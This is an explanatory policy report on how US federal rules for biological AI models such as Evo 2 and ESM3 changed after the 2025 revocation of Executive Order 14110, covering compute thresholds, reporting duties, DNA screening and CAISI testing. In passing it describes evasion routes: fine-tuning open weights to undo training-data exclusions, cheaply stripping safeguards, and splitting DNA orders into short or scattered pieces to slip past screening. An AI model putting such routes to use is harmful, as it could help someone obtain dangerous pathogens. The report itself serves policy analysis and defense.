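# US policy on biological AI models after the 2025 revocation of Executive Order 14110

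## What are biological AI models, and what did the 2023 order ask of them?

Biological AI models are AI models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA, RNA and protein sequences or the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations, work out protein structures and design molecules that do not occur in nature. The same abilities might help someone make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained primarily on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. According to a note in the U.S. Code, a new order revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. Since then, the federal government has dealt with biological AI through plans, model testing, conditions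 on research money and bills in Congress. These measures differ considerably in whom they bind, and some may bind no one.

### What the models learn from and produce

A team from the Arc Institute (a nonprofit research institute in California), Stanford University, the chipmaker Nvidia and elsewhere released Evo 2, a genome model, in February 2025. DNA is a string written in four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. During training, Evo 2 takes in a stretch of genome and assigns each letter a probability of coming next. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives the correct letter a slightly higher probability. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, archaea, plants, animals, fungi and the viruses that infect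 bacteria. The data had no labels marking where genes begin or what they do. In an interview published by Stanford University (2025), one of the developers compared Evo 2 to ChatGPT, which continues text in much the same way.

A biologist can judge a mutation by comparing the probabilities that Evo 2 gives the sequence with and without it. If the mutation sharply lowers the probability, that suggests such a change rarely survives evolution. Brixi and colleagues found sharp drops where textbooks would predict them, for instance at the three letters that mark the start of a protein. To generate DNA, the biologist supplies an opening sequence and the model continues it. Given 10,500 letters of a yeast chromosome, Evo 2 produced 330,000 letters containing recognizable genes, though fewer than in the same length of real yeast DNA.

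That makes Evo 2 a biological design tool, meaning a model or program that proposes or evaluates new biological designs. Other software can guide its output. In one experiment, Evo 2 proposed DNA in pieces of 128 letters, two other models predicted how open or tightly packed each piece would be inside a mouse cell, and the team kept the pieces closest to the pattern it wanted. The preprint supported these designs only with the models' predictions. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026, also reports experimental validation.

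Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. This seems to have worked, since the model's output was effectively random when Brixi and colleagues tried to make it generate proteins of human viruses. But they warn that further training for a specific task may get around the precaution, and anyone can download Evo 2's parameters and attempt this because it is an open-weight model.

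Protein models cover less of the genome than genome models, which also have to handle DNA that doesn't code for proteins. Only about 2% of human DNA does, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, and their order largely determines how the protein folds and what it does. The company EvolutionaryScale introduced the protein model ESM3 in 2024. According to the developers' account, Biohub's *ESM3*, training hides parts of a protein's sequence, structure and description of function, and the model has to predict them. Given a few requirements, the model can start from a fully blank protein and generate a new one.

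The developers tried this on green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. They gave ESM3 the structure of a few key positions, made 96 of the proteins it generated, and found one that was unlike any known protein and glowed about one-fiftieth as brightly as natural ones. They then used that protein as the starting point for a second round of 96, which included one about as bright as those in nature. It differs from its closest known relative at 96 of its 229 positions. Biohub released successors to ESM3 in May 2026, but the experiment still clearly shows what "design" means here. The model proposed candidates, and people in a laboratory had to make and test them.

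A general-purpose model is usually a large language model, trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. It answers questions about a virus in prose, and can explain a paper or help plan an experiment. Evo 2, a biological model, takes in DNA and outputs DNA or a score, and a user needs some knowledge of biology to interpret either. In a commentary on the order, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, said a chatbot might help a malicious person gather information and form a plan. It said a biological design tool might help that person design a new pathogen or toxin, or alter a known sequence just enough that a safety check no longer detects it.

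### Training compute, and the estimate for Evo 2

The order sorted models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

Counting operations is a crude way to find dangerous models, but it has practical advantages. In *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, the AI governance researcher Heim (2024) explains that a developer can estimate the count before training begins. Outsiders may be able to verify it without access to the model's design, and a developer who reduces it to escape a rule will usually end up with a weaker model. Heim wants thresholds based on this count to serve only as a first filter for models that deserve closer examination.

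For models of this kind there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is the unit in which a model processes data; for Evo 2 it is one DNA letter. The 6 comes from counting operations. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model computes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, so four more operations. Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters and its training ran over 9.3 trillion tokens:

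6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about twenty times the order's biological threshold of 10^23. Brixi and colleagues give 2.25 × 10^24, which comes from using the same formula with a more exact count of 40.3 billion parameters. Their figure ignores some technical details, such as the numerical precision of the calculations, but it would have to be about twenty times too high for the model to fall below the threshold.

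It's easy to undercount the tokens, though, because the formula counts each token every time the model processes it. EvolutionaryScale lists 98 billion parameters and 771 billion *unique* tokens for the largest ESM3. With those figures, the formula gives about 4.5 × 10^23, less than half of the roughly 10^24 that the company reports. The gap suggests that ESM3's training went over the data more than twice.

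### The definition and the two thresholds

Three sections of the order matter for biological models. Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model", section 4.2(a) lists what companies must report, and section 4.2(b) sets the computing thresholds for reporting.

The definition is long. Its text is in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a copy in an online archive of AI laws and policies. A dual-use foundation model

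- is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels);
- has tens of billions of parameters or more;
- can be put to use in many different settings; and
- performs at a high level, or could with easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

One such task is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The order's other two examples are powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse, because a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training can often remove them, as Paul Scharre explained in an annotated copy of the order from the think tank CNAS (2023).

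This describes ChatGPT's underlying model better than it describes Evo 2. Is nine trillion letters of DNA "broad data"? One could argue it either way, and whether a model performs well at dangerous tasks is something nobody knows before testing it. Section 4.2(b) got around the difficulty, at least for a while. It told the Secretary of Commerce to work out technical conditions for the models that had to be reported. Until those existed, the Secretary was to require reports, in the words of the Federal Register (2023), for "any model" in either of two groups:

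- models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the data;
- models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations.

Neither line mentions a number of parameters or any evidence of danger. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, an early 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, treats them as two separate interim categories, and that seems the natural reading.

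The word "primarily" left a gap, as Epoch AI also pointed out. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter language model for science, was trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included protein databases, but most of the data was text, so it probably fell outside the biological category. A much larger language model, trained with 10^25 operations, could include every known protein sequence in its training data and still not have to be reported under either threshold. Heim thought this would be easy to fix by covering any model trained with biological data, regardless of its other training data. That would close the gap, but without a minimum share or amount of biological data, it would also cover many ordinary language models.

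### A duty to report

Section 4.2(a) gave Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duty on companies that were developing such models or showed an intent to. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry for the sake of national defense. Companies had to keep the government informed about

- their training activities, under way or planned, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
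- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the company guarded them;
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any testing they had already done on certain dangers. The first danger listed was helping non-state actors develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

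Section 4.2 required companies to report, but not to get a license. It did not let Commerce block a training run, delay a release or order a company to fix problems its tests had found. Companies had to describe their security measures, but the order set no minimum standard for them. In the interim, it also didn't require biological testing, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to send.

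The duty did bind private companies. In January 2024, the White House announced in a fact sheet that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report to Commerce. Commerce later proposed a standing reporting rule but had not finished it when the order was revoked.

### Why the biological number was a thousand times lower

The order does not explain its thresholds, but it probably set a lower one for biological models because they are small compared with language models. In early 2024, the largest biological model in Epoch AI's database had taken about as much compute to train as GPT-3, a language model three years older. In a longer paper with Leonie Koessler, Heim estimated that specialized biological tools need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models. A single threshold of 10^26 would have missed all the biological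 models, including any that could help design a pathogen.

A lower threshold also covers developers with far less money. The order separately required reporting of large computing clusters, starting at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations and 17 minutes to perform 10^23. Heim assumed in 2024 a price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, and such a chip could plausibly sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second in a well-run job. At those rates, 10^23 operations cost about $125,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford, and 10^26 cost $125 million.

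This was one reason Heim had reservations about the biological threshold. The other was that the case for any compute threshold depends on risk growing with compute, and there was little evidence of this for biological models. Heim and Koessler thought data quality mattered much more for specialized biological tools than for general-purpose models. They were less doubtful about large language-type models of biology, a group that includes Evo 2 and ESM3.

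### The other biological provisions

Section 4.4 of the order gave federal agencies instructions on AI and weapons of mass destruction, "with a particular focus on biological weapons".

| Part of section 4.4 | Who had to act | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(i) | Department of Homeland Security | Assess how AI could help people make such weapons, and report to the president on which types of model pose a risk and how to regulate or oversee them |
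| (a)(ii) | Department of Defense | Commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, including models trained on biological data and the government's own pathogen datasets |
| (b)(i) | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Write a framework to encourage sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA to screen orders and customers |
| (b)(ii) | NIST | Work with industry on technical specifications and good practice for screening |
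| (b)(iii) | Agencies that fund life-science research | Make it a condition of funding that researchers buy from sellers that follow the framework |
| (b)(iv) | Department of Homeland Security | Devise stress tests for the screening systems and report on the results every year |

The screening provisions are in an AI order because a design on a computer is harmless until someone makes the molecule, and most researchers order their DNA from a company. The framework, which the White House published in 2024, did not itself oblige those companies to screen, but it put pressure on them because federally funded laboratories would have to buy from sellers that followed it. CSET welcomed the requirement and expected it to reach most biological research, but not a lone attacker without federal funding. It wrote that reaching such a person would take an act of Congress.

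## What did the January 2025 revocation end, and what did it leave standing?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. On January 23, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it.

The first step was Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025), which is mostly a list of Biden-era directives that Trump revoked. A follow-up order from March 2025, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, puts the total at 78. Order 14110 takes up one line, item (ggg), between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, but gives no reason for revoking the AI order or its biological threshold.

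The second step was Executive Order 14179. Section 5 required three White House advisers (for science and technology, for AI and crypto, and for national security) to review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under the old order. They had to identify any that might conflict with the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to, as far as the law allowed. Until those changes were final, they had to grant every available exemption. The order set no deadline for the review and did not require anyone to publish the results.

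Both orders bind federal officials. Neither requires anything of a private developer.

### Why the threshold fell at once

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. The 10^23 threshold existed only in Executive Order 14110. Congress had not put it in a statute, and the Commerce Department had not put it in a regulation, so the revocation ended it.

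The duty on companies was less direct, because they had to obey demands from Commerce under the Defense Production Act rather than the order itself. On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that surveys defense-related industries, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", but the regulation that would have required them was still a proposal when Trump took office. After the revocation, Commerce no longer had an instruction to ask for reports, and no standing rule required companies to report unasked.

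Measures with their own legal basis are harder to remove. A finished regulation normally stays in force until the agency has proposed a change, taken public comments and issued a new rule. This is presumably why Order 14179 let agencies "propose" rescissions and offer exemptions in the meantime. A statute lasts until Congress changes it or it expires. Order 14148 also didn't change the authority that the law gives agencies, so Commerce kept its power to question companies.

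### The reporting rule that Commerce proposed

BIS published its proposal for regular reporting in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. It would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and anyone located in the country. They would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they were doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

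- training any AI model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast internal networking.

After a developer notified BIS, the agency would have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer. A developer that stopped either reportable activity would still have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

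The 10^23 trigger appears only in the rule's preamble, which is explanatory and not binding. There, BIS wrote that such biological models "will be addressed in a separate survey". Under the rule as drafted, a biological model would have had to cross the same 10^26 threshold as a chatbot. Evo 2 would have needed about 44 times as much training compute to reach it, and ESM3 nearly 100 times as much.

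The rest of the document fits this reading. BIS expected the rule to reach between zero and 15 "well-resourced technology companies". It also wrote that all or virtually all models in use fell below the order's minimum threshold. That was a fair description of the 10^26 threshold, but ESM3 had passed the biological threshold a few months earlier.

BIS did not say why it left the biological models out. One possible reason is that including them would have complicated its argument that the rule would hardly affect small organizations, which rested on the enormous computing power needed to cross the thresholds. Start-ups and university laboratories could afford a run of 10^23 operations, and the proposal's definition of a company expressly allowed for academic institutions and research centers.

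A separate survey was also practical because BIS could send one without first writing a regulation, as it had in January 2024. But such a survey reaches only the developers BIS has identified, and collects their answers only once. BIS does not seem to have announced a biological survey before the revocation. Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, supported a separate threshold for these models in its comment on the proposal, but wanted BIS to define it more clearly.

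The comment period for the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), closed on October 11, 2024. The Biden administration left office without publishing a final rule, according to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, Robusto's explainer for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Trump then froze unfinished regulations across the government until his appointees had reviewed them. In February 2026, an online tracker still showed no final rule. Commerce does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal, so it is best described as dormant and not binding.

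Commerce's unfinished rule would also be awkward to revive as written, because it cites Order 14110 as part of its legal authority and takes its list of required information from it. If Commerce had finished the rule before the revocation, it would probably have stayed in force for a while afterward, but it would have covered no known biological model.

### Did anyone report a biological model?

Commerce collected initial responses to the January 2024 survey from major AI developers and computing providers, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The note does not say that any response concerned a biological model. The later promise of a separate survey suggests that the first one left these models out, though BIS never said so.

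The Defense Production Act generally bars the government from disclosing confidential business information that it collects this way, so a company could have filed a report without outsiders knowing. The lack of any publicly known filing therefore isn't strong evidence that no company filed.

ESM3 is the clearest test case because a company, EvolutionaryScale, released it while the order was in force, and it was well over the biological threshold. Nothing public seems to confirm that EvolutionaryScale filed a report on it with Commerce. Evo 2 is less clear. Its developers released it a month after the revocation, so they must have done most of the training while the order still applied, and the order covered training under way as well as finished models. But the order addressed "companies" without defining the word, and the Arc Institute is a nonprofit. BIS's proposed definition would have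 settled the question by including nonprofits.

The biological threshold was in force for almost 15 months. It may never have produced a single report.

### Section 705, the power behind the reports

The reporting duty rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Trump's orders did not change. The section allows the president to obtain information from "any person" by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including by requiring reports, inspecting records and premises, and taking sworn testimony. The information must serve the enforcement or administration of the Act, which includes studies of how well US industry can support the national defense. Executive Order 13603, issued in 2012 and not on Trump's list of revocations, delegates this power to Commerce, which has delegated it to BIS.

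The Bureau of Industry and Security uses section 705 for ordinary purposes, such as a survey of drug ingredients. On a page about the survey, the bureau tells the selected organizations that the law requires them to respond.

Under Section 705, BIS can only ask questions, and it has to connect them to the national defense. In the 2024 proposal, BIS argued that manufacturers already used AI in military aircraft, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, so the government needed to know which powerful models existed and how reliable and secure they were. It added that hostile states or groups might use such models to develop weapons, and that test results would help the government decide whether it had to invest in countermeasures.

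The last argument fits biological models best. It is also the furthest from what people usually mean by an industrial survey, although the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security. Robusto reports that some Republicans in Congress considered the whole AI reporting scheme a flawed use of the Act. The order ended before the dispute was settled.

A future Secretary of Commerce could probably survey developers of biological models without a new executive order or law. The Bureau of Industry and Security already had an approved procedure for collecting information from industry, which it had planned to use for the AI reports required under Executive Order 14110. Developers would have to respond, but the survey would need a defense rationale, and the Defense Production Act would have to be in force at the time.

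That last condition has become less certain than it sounds. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) names four provisions that are exempt from expiry, and section 705 is not among them. Since the revocation, the expiry date has moved several times:

- On September 30, 2025, most of the Act's authorities expired, as the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* describes.
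- In November 2025, Congress extended the Act to January 30, 2026.
- In December 2025, the annual defense act extended it again, to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).
- In September 2026, a stopgap spending law moved the date to December 11, 2026.

The stopgap passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, and became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Defense Production Act's new expiry date appears in section 2004 of the Senate draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, which summarizes the bill Congress passed, also lists an extension of the Act. The government has continued to use the Act, announcing up to $150 million under it for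 oil refineries on October 8, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

Congress renewed the Act after September 30, but only for about ten weeks. Unless Congress extends it again, section 705 will lapse after December 11, 2026, and BIS will lose its authority under that section to demand new reports. The Act previously lapsed from October into November 2025.

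A longer renewal has support in the House. In April 2026, the Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill to overhaul the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The bill would let more officials collect information, including about agencies' strategies for using the Act. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) also had before it an amendment to the annual defense bill that would rewrite the Act.

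### What became of the order's other products

Order 14110 had set dozens of other tasks. Some produced finished documents, which the revocation could not undo, and others produced institutions or instructions that later officials could keep, change or drop. The following tasks matter most for biological models or for federal AI policy more broadly.

| Product | Whom it binds | What became of it |
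|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Nobody; developers work with it voluntarily | Survived; renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 |
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Federal agencies | Still in effect in late January 2025, but under review |
| White House budget office memoranda on federal use and purchase of AI | Federal agencies | Replaced in April 2025 |
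| Homeland Security report on AI and weapons of mass destruction | Nobody | Published in 2024 |
| National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | Nobody | Published in March 2025, after the revocation |
| Framework for screening DNA and RNA orders | Recipients of federal research money, through funding conditions | Outlived the order; in May 2025 Trump ordered its revision or replacement |
| Proposed rule on foreign customers who train large models on US cloud services | Nobody unless finished; then US cloud companies | Not final when Biden left office, and frozen in January 2025 |

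Robusto points out that Commerce set up the safety institute inside NIST under powers it already had. The revocation removed some of the institute's assignments but did not affect its legal basis. People often assume the order created the institute because its launch was announced a day after the order.

Before the change of government, the U.S. AI Safety Institute had also begun to look at biological models directly. Its request for public comment, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, describes them as models that can help analyze, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. This class is far wider than the order's because it has no compute threshold, so a small program on a laboratory computer could belong to it. But the institute was only asking for advice, and nobody had to register or report a model for fitting the description.

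The national security memorandum on AI survived January 20 because Biden had issued it as a separate directive, and Trump did not include it in his first list of rescissions. But Order 14148 told the national security adviser to review every such memorandum from Biden's term and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. Robusto noted that much of the AI memorandum's guidance depended on the safety institute, so changes there could weaken it without a formal repeal. It is less clear whether the memorandum still has any force. Even if it does, it is addressed to federal agencies and would not restore a reporting duty for private developers.

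## What does the 2025 AI Action Plan do about biological risk?

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, six months after the revocation. In it, the administration acknowledged that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens. It recommended stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA and government testing of AI models. It did not bring back the 10^23 threshold or propose any other duty to report a biological model. The plan mentions "biological foundation models" only in a proposal to collect more DNA data for training them.

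### A list of recommendations

Executive Order 14179, the January 2025 order that started the review of Biden's AI policies, also called for an action plan within 180 days (AI Law Wiki, *America's AI Action Plan*). Three of the president's advisers signed the plan. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gives its objective in the introduction as "to articulate policy recommendations".

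The plan's biosecurity actions are recommendations with no legal force, including the one that begins with the word "Require". An agency has to write that requirement into the terms of its grants to bind a university, and the government generally needs a statute or a regulation to bind a company that takes no federal money. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the plan as "enacted", which makes it sound like a law, but also notes that it applies mainly to the government.

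Federal agencies still have a reason to follow the plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the writing of the plan and oversees its implementation, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. Trump also issued three executive orders on the day of the plan's release, but they concern the language models that agencies buy, AI exports and permits for data centers.

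### Screening orders for DNA

Under the heading "Invest in Biosecurity", the White House recommended requiring all institutions that receive federal money for scientific research to get synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make DNA in a laboratory, from suppliers that screen orders thoroughly and verify their customers. It also wanted a way to enforce this requirement, because under the 2024 framework suppliers only attested that they followed the rules. The White House did not say which agency should act.

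Trump had already ordered most of this in May 2025. Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, required agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security points out in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary written soon after the plan's release, that the recommendation mirrors the May order, which renewed a funding condition from Biden's Order 14110.

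The new framework was due in early August 2025, but the White House did not issue it until November 5, 2026. The administration may have returned seriously to the subject only that year. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, it was reviving biosecurity efforts in August 2026, years after cutting the departments responsible.

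Nucleic acid synthesis screening is the only action under the heading that has clearly led to binding requirements. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from approved suppliers, and NIST will verify the screening, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but does not cover privately funded laboratories, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats.

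### Sharing data about suspicious customers

The White House also recommended that OSTP bring government and industry together to work out how DNA suppliers could share data on potentially fraudulent or malicious customers.

One reason to do this is split ordering. A customer who wants a dangerous sequence can divide it into pieces, order them from different suppliers and join them in a laboratory. Each supplier sees only its own piece, which may look harmless. Hopkins suggests a central database to which suppliers would report possible split orders and other suspicious behavior. NIST would choose or accredit an independent organization to run it, and suppliers could not see each other's orders. Hopkins expects Congress would have to fund it.

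The recommendation is addressed to OSTP and would not require any company to take part. OSTP does not appear to have announced such a system as of early December 2026. The November screening policy covers part of the problem, since NTI reports that flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. Investigators could then connect orders placed with two companies, but only if both companies had flagged them.

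The policy also requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 letters. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, warned that an attacker could order many short pieces from different suppliers and assemble them (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on one in *Science*). In the same report, Drew Endy of Stanford said that NIST has a lot to do in little time and may not get the funding. A shared database would add to NIST's work.

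### Testing models for national security risks

In the last action under "Invest in Biosecurity," the White House recommended that CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, work with national security agencies and research institutions to build "national security-related AI evaluations" and keep them up to date.

The identical sentence appears in a separate part of the plan on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. There, the White House also recommended that CAISI

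- evaluate frontier systems together with their developers for national security risks, with help from agencies that have expertise in biological and other weapons;
- assess the systems of foreign adversaries for security vulnerabilities, including hidden "backdoors".

It wanted federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for this kind of work.

The plan assigns all of this work to agencies, and it gives CAISI no power to demand access to a model, delay its release or make a developer fix a problem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already told CAISI in June 2025 to evaluate models for risks that included biosecurity, and to make voluntary agreements with AI companies. By January 2026, the House Science Committee was describing CAISI as testing the most advanced American and foreign models.

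Hopkins welcomed these actions but worried about how CAISI would use its limited resources. AI companies already run long and expensive series of biological tests, and if CAISI copied them, it might spend much of its time on lesser dangers. Hopkins would have CAISI start with the worst outcomes, above all a pandemic, and identify which model abilities could contribute to them before designing the tests.

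### Frontier systems and biological models

Most frontier systems are large language models, which Hopkins argues pose a different danger from biological AI models. A language model mainly increases the number of people who could make a biological weapon. It might, for example, explain how to make a known pathogen for which vaccines or treatments exist. Some biological models could also help more people make a weapon, but they might make the worst possible attack worse too, by designing a new pathogen that spreads more easily or evades existing treatments and detection methods. If CAISI tested only frontier language models, it could miss this second danger.

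CAISI could test a genome model without departing from the plan, which does not define "frontier" and, under "Invest in Biosecurity", refers to AI evaluations without restricting them to frontier systems. But the White House did not ask CAISI to test genome models and gave no criteria for choosing which models to test.

Hopkins thought that very few biological models deserved such a test in 2025. Even Evo 2, the largest at the time, was small next to frontier language models, but Hopkins points out that biological training data may give such models more worrying biological abilities. The guide suggests that CAISI select models by several factors, including

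- the biological data used in training;
- how general the model is and how well it works with other models;
- how far it can act on its own;
- its number of parameters and training compute.

CAISI would then approach the developers and offer to test their models under voluntary agreements.

Hopkins's list could cover a smaller model trained on unusually dangerous data, which the 2023 order's compute threshold would have missed. But a developer could not easily tell in advance whether a model qualified. This uncertainty matters less for voluntary testing than it would for a legal duty.

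CAISI would also need different tests for biological models. Evaluators often test language models by asking them a fixed set of questions. *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025) notes that this does not work for biological models, because they do not produce ordinary language. Some existing measures of scientific performance could be adapted, but some dangerous abilities have no such measure. For example, few developers would measure how well their model designs DNA that evades a supplier's screening, because no legitimate user needs that ability.

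Language models can now operate biological models, so the boundary between the two is also becoming less clear. Testing a language model alone may therefore understate what it can do with a biological model such as Evo 2, while a test of only Evo 2 would not show how much easier a language model makes it for a non-expert to use.

### What biosecurity groups had asked for

The administration invited public comments before writing the plan and received more than 10,000. Hopkins and colleagues Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby wrote the Johns Hopkins center's submission in March 2025, and Carter and Teran wrote NTI's, *Public Comment*. Both submissions included DNA screening and government testing of AI models among their main requests, and each made a request specific to biological models.

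| Request | Made by | What the White House put in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or strengthen the screening of DNA orders | Both | A condition on federal research funding, with enforcement |
| Update the screening rules every two years | NTI | No schedule |
| Have the AI Safety Institute, or a successor, work on biological risks | Both | Evaluations led by CAISI |
| Concentrate on abilities that could lead to mass casualties | Johns Hopkins | No ranking of biological risks |
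| Issue guidance on *in silico* research, done entirely on a computer, for biological models | Johns Hopkins | Nothing |
| Fund research on guardrails for biological models and for AI agents in the life sciences | NTI | Research on controlling AI systems in general |
| Give researchers better data and more computing power | Johns Hopkins | Several measures for both |
| Train people in both AI and biology | Johns Hopkins | General AI training, and recruitment of AI researchers |
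| Take the lead abroad on AI safety and DNA screening | NTI | Work with allies on screening |

The White House adopted the main requests on screening and testing, but not the ones about biological models. Carter and Teran had described those models as a separate problem, because future versions might help design pathogens worse than any in history and methods for evaluating the models were underdeveloped. The White House instead recommended a general research program to make frontier systems easier to understand and control, which could produce something useful for a genome model but isn't intended to.

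The submissions' influence on the plan is hard to judge. Trump ordered a new screening framework in May, after the two groups asked the government to keep the old one, and Lutnick gave CAISI its biosecurity role in June. The plan may simply have collected decisions the administration had already made.

The plan covers international screening only briefly. The White House wrote that working with allies would be essential once the tools and enforcement had matured. Commercial incentives may also help. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening in order to sell in the United States.

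### More data and more open models

The plan does more to encourage biological AI than to oversee it. The White House recommended minimum quality standards for biological and other scientific data used to train AI. It also suggested exploring a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, partly because the data would help train biological models. Another recommendation was to fund automated laboratories, including biology laboratories, that researchers can operate remotely.

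The White House promised a "supportive environment" for open-weight models and left the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer". It recommended giving academics and start-ups better access to computing power and encouraging smaller businesses to adopt open models. It made no exception for biological models, so the plan does not call for a safety test before a developer releases one.

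The plan attaches some security conditions to data. Federally funded researchers would have to disclose only the "non-proprietary" and "non-sensitive" datasets that AI models use in their work, and restricted federal data would stay in secure computing environments. But the plan does not define "sensitive" or mention pathogens in these conditions, and its proposal for the sequencing program does not exclude them.

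Hopkins would add one, or at least restrict access to the dangerous data. Evo 2's developers left such data out of the model's training, but this offers less protection if the data are public, because users can train an open-weight model on them later. Hopkins therefore wants CAISI to set standards for dangerous datasets before the government encourages wider use of open biological models. Hopkins also recommends that automated laboratories verify the samples they receive and keep records of users and experiments.

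Some of the promotional measures received funding quickly. By January 2026, according to the House Science Committee, the National Science Foundation had offered up to $100 million for a network of remotely operated laboratories. It had also committed $75 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science, and Nvidia was adding $77 million to that project. Both programs serve science in general, though biologists could benefit from them.

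In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up research with AI and other new technologies. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) presents the mission alongside a research policy meant to limit biological risks. The executive order behind the mission requires the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers with federal scientific data and use them to train scientific models. Biotechnology is one of the mission's priority fields.

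The order includes security requirements, including rules on classified information, cybersecurity and user vetting. These would apply to a biological model on the department's platform, but they mainly control who can access it. Meeting them would not show whether the model could help someone design a pathogen, and they do not cover a company that trains a similar model on its own computers.

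## Which AI models does the federal government test for biological risk?

The federal government mainly tests general-purpose models for biological risk. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examines language models that developers volunteer and open-weight models, which it can download without permission. It doesn't appear to have published a test of any biological AI model, such as Evo 2 or ESM3. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a separate system for reviewing powerful models before release, but that system deals with hacking, and the order doesn't mention biology.

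### CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

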